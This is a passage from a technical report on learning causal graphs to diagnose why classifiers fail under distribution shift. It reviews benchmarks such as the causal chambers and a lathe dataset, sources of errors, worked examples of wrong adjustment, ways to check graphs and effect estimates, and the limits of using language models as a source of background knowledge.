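In *The Causal Chambers* (2024), Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann avoided simulation by building two computer-controlled devices whose physics they understand well. One is a wind tunnel with fans, a hatch and barometers, and the other is the light tunnel on which Goddard and Xiang later tested their classifier. Gamella and colleagues checked the devices' causal graphs with randomized experiments.

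GES recovered the strong linear effects of the light source on the light sensors from observational data. It had difficulty with the nonlinear effects of the angles of two polarizing filters, and with some small additional lights whose effect is noticeable only when the main light is dim or the filters block it. A second algorithm, which also used interventional data, had the same difficulties. On time series from the wind tunnel, PCMCI+, an extension of the algorithm in the dam study, found few of the true arrows and did about as well as random guessing, even though the data suited its assumptions.

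The small lights show a danger in using learned graphs to diagnose shifts. If most of the records come from bright conditions, an algorithm may miss an arrow that matters only in dim ones, and that arrow may be the reason a classifier fails when it moves to a dim site. Gamella and colleagues warn that success in the chambers may not carry over to more complex systems.

### A lathe with an expert's graph

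A factory machine is closer to the systems in this report's cases. *Enabling Joint Benchmarking of Automated Root Cause Analysis and Causal Discovery* (Mehling, Pieper and colleagues, 2026) presents 170 recordings of a computer-controlled lathe in normal production and 100 recordings of simulated faults with known causes. Experts validated a causal graph of the machine's 92 variables and alarms. The researchers ran four algorithms, including FGES (a faster version of GES), with default settings.

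| | Coolant | Hydraulics | Probe | Whole lathe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 15 | 17 | 11 | 92 |
| Arrows in the expert graph | 10 | 18 | 15 | 104 |
| F1 score of PC and FCI | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| SHD of PC and FCI | 14 | 13 | 10 | 99 |
| SHD of FGES | 30 | 33 | 17 | 157 |
| SHD of PCMCI | 14 | 37 | 26 | 264 |

A graph with no arrows would have an SHD equal to the number of arrows in the expert graph. PC did worse than this on the coolant system and barely better on the whole lathe, while FGES and PCMCI did worse everywhere. Tuning the algorithms' settings might improve these results.

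Mehling and colleagues then used the graphs to look for the causes of the simulated faults. Their method keeps only the variables that, according to the graph, could have caused an alarm, and ranks them by how recently they changed, starting with the most recent. The next table compares this method with the same ranking without a graph. A score of 1 means that the faulty variables always came first.

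| Graph | Coolant | Hydraulics | Probe | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| PC or FCI | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| FGES | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| PCMCI | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Expert | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

In these figures, every learned graph did worse on average than no graph, and only the expert graph clearly helped. This does not support the conclusion by Mehling and colleagues that even imperfect learned graphs significantly improve fault diagnosis. The expert graph helped even more when the method had to consider all 92 variables, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.24 for the ranking without a graph. The researchers do not report how learned graphs performed in that harder test.

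Randomly adding and removing arrows in the expert graph lowered its F1 score from 1.0 to 0.3. As the F1 score fell, the median diagnosis score dropped from about 0.75 to 0.45, and the results became more variable.

### Where the errors come from

Hidden confounders produce false edges, as the unrecorded storms did for PC. *Causal Discovery in Practice* (Hügle, 2023) gives the example of a factory welding robot that reports more serious failures when its weld seams are worse, because the welding temperature affects both.

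Small samples mainly cause algorithms to miss real edges. If two variables have a partial correlation of 0.1, Fisher's Z test on 200 missions will detect it less than a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 780 missions.

Near-violations of faithfulness increase the required sample further. Suppose a heavy payload raises fuel use, but planners fly heavy drones more slowly, which almost cancels the increase and leaves a correlation of 0.05. Detecting this correlation with 80% probability takes over 3,000 missions. The wind tunnel has a mode that deliberately creates this problem by adjusting the fans to keep the air pressure constant.

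An unsuitable independence test can add false edges or miss real ones. Hügle studied data that mix categories with continuous measurements, as factory records often do, and found that dividing the measurements into bins makes the tests less accurate and leads to wrong graphs. His own test, which compares each record with its nearest neighbours, was more accurate than existing ones, especially on small samples.

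When variables are measured with error, collecting more data can make the learned graph worse. Suppose temperature affects fuel use only through ice, with correlations of −0.6 between temperature and ice and 0.7 between ice and fuel use. If a fifth of the variance in recorded ice is measurement error, conditioning on recorded ice does not fully control for the true amount, so temperature and fuel use still have a partial correlation of −0.13. PC would retain a false edge between them in about four out of five samples of 500 missions, and in almost every sample of 5,000.

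### From a wrong arrow to a wrong effect

Suppose crews switch on a drone's wing heater for a random half of flights. The heater prevents ice and also keeps the camera lens clear.

| | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with ice | 40% | 10% |
| Success rate without ice | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Success rate with ice | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Success rate over all flights | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The heater raises the success rate by 0.17. Suppose the learned graph contains ice → heater instead of heater → ice, which looks plausible because crews might turn on the heater when they see ice. Ice is actually a mediator, but it is a confounder in the learned graph, so the back-door criterion requires the analyst to adjust for it. The adjustment removes the 0.12 that comes from preventing ice, leaving an estimated effect of only 0.05. If the analyst used this estimate to check a classifier, as AIR does,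 a classifier that correctly predicted a difference of 0.17 could fail the check.

Adjusting for a collider can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose 80% of missions succeed at both base A and base B. Crews inspect every drone after a failed mission. After a successful one, they inspect 10% of drones at A and 40% at B. Base and success both influence inspection, which makes it a collider. But the log dates each inspection to the morning of the flight, so the analyst puts inspection in the first tier, before the choice of base. The algorithm can then draw arrows from inspection to base and success but not in the other direction, and the analyst adjusts for inspection as a confounder.

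Among inspected drones, the success rate is 0.29 at A and 0.62 at B, because A inspects few drones that succeeded. All uninspected drones succeeded, so they add nothing to the difference between the bases. Since 40% of all missions led to an inspection, the adjusted difference is 0.4 × (0.62 − 0.29) = 0.13 in favour of B, although the bases are equally good.

### Checking a graph without knowing the truth

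Resampling the records, as Sani and colleagues did, can expose edges that are due to chance, but it cannot detect an error that every resample shares. With 5,000 missions, the false edge caused by measurement error would appear in nearly all the graphs.

Comparing algorithms has a similar limitation, because algorithms that use the same kind of tests can make the same mistakes. PC and FCI use the same kind, and on the lathe they agreed perfectly but were both mostly wrong. Disagreement is more informative than agreement. In *CauSec*, the study of tools that search software for vulnerabilities, four algorithms produced 3,632 candidate graphs under four settings. About 75% of the graphs did not connect app size to either the supposed cause or the outcome, although the researchers considered it a plausible confounder. In 42% of the graphs, a variable the researchers had not planned to adjust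 for appeared as a possible confounder. The researchers kept a graph based on domain knowledge.

An analyst can also test the independences that a graph implies, preferably on records that the algorithm has not used. The wrong graph in the inspection example implies that base and success are independent given inspection, but they are not, so the test would expose the error. The wrong heater graph is harder to detect because heater, ice and success are all directly connected in both the true graph and the wrong one, so neither graph implies any independence among them. But if the records include humidity, the wrong graph implies that humidity and heater are independent given ice, which the data would contradict.

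A single unusual event can provide further evidence. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, test whether a graph can explain how a disturbance spread. Suppose a drone's temperature sensor fails, ice builds up and fuel use reaches a level that normally occurs on one flight in 10,000. If the graph lacks the arrow from ice to fuel use, it offers no explanation. One of the tests takes the smallest probability, $p$, of any variable's value given its supposed causes, leaving out the variable where the fault began. With $L$ other variables, the p-value is

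$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

For $p = 0.0001$ and four other variables, this is 0.0004, so one flight is enough to reject the graph. With the correct graph, the same fuel use would be normal for that amount of ice. The analyst has to know where the fault began, or at least the maximum number of faults. Choosing the flight because its fuel use was extreme would bias the test. The test is also unlikely to detect errors that do not make the event look more surprising, such as an unnecessary arrow.

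### Checking an estimated effect

Refutation tests check the estimated effect, not the graph. For four tools, *CauSec* estimated the effect of reporting alerts from third-party code on the probability that an alert is correct. The table shows the original estimates and the results of three of the tests.

| Tool | Original estimate | Placebo cause | Random subsets | Simulated hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
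| Semgrep | 0.109 | −0.015 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| CodeQL | −0.057 | 0.008 | −0.074 | 0.628 |
| CogniCrypt | −0.310 | −0.001 | −0.257 | −0.122 |
| CryptoGuard | 0.043 | 0.083 | −0.003 | −0.161 |

The placebo test cast doubt on the estimate for CryptoGuard because a meaningless variable had a larger estimated effect than the real one. Different estimation methods also disagreed about the direction of the real variable's effect. The estimate for CodeQL passed the placebo and subset tests, but it changed sign when the researchers simulated a hidden confounder. That is a surprisingly large change for a confounder they set to be weak. One possible reason is that few alerts come from the developers' own code, so altering a small share of the records can change that group a lot.

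The sensitivity analysis in the section on AIR gives how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a verdict. That strength is easier to judge when compared with a recorded confounder. In the first section's example, region produced a bias of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A hidden confounder half as strong in both respects would add 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which is too little to explain away the adjusted effect of 0.10, but one as strong as region would be enough. The calculation cannot establish whether such a confounder exists.

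A small experiment can confirm the direction of the arrow between the heater and ice. If crews switch on the heater at random and record whether ice forms, about 32 flights with the heater and 32 without give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in ice from 40% to 10% of flights. Detecting the heater's effect on success takes about 78 flights in each group, because success also depends on other things. Experiments are less useful for weak effects, which take many more flights to detect, and nobody can randomize the weather or a patient's age.

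### Language models as a source of background knowledge

When experiments are impossible, an analyst can ask a language model which variable causes which. *Step-by-Step Causality* (Ding, Ye-Hao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the answers can change with the wording of the question, are sometimes unstable, and rarely come with a reliable measure of confidence.

Ding and colleagues' own method, Tree-Query, splits the question of how each pair of variables is related into smaller questions about back-door paths, independence, hidden confounders and direction. Several "experts", which are language models given different instructions, vote on each answer. Other agents then present counter-arguments, and the method lowers its confidence if the experts' answers change. If nine out of ten answers are "yes" at first and six out of ten are "yes" after the counter-arguments, the confidence score is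 0.53. Ding and colleagues report that Tree-Query recovers graphs better than asking a language model directly. The method uses no data, and its confidence score measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct.

The paper also proves that the method finds the right relation if it consults enough experts. With four questions per pair and experts who are each wrong 30% of the time, 55 experts per question are enough for 95% reliability. But the proof assumes that the experts make mistakes independently. If they are all the same language model, they will probably share many mistakes, which adding more experts will not correct.

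Tests on well-known graphs may also overstate what language models can do, because the models may have seen the answers in training. *CauTion* uses six standard networks from a public repository and a newly constructed one about an airport. The new network is a better test of reasoning about unfamiliar systems.

Diagnosing a shift often depends on facts that no public text contains. A language model may have learned from such text that ice increases fuel use, but not whether the planners at a particular base check the wind before they assign a mission. It is therefore safer to treat its suggestions as arrows and missing variables to investigate than as required arrows, which a discovery algorithm cannot remove.
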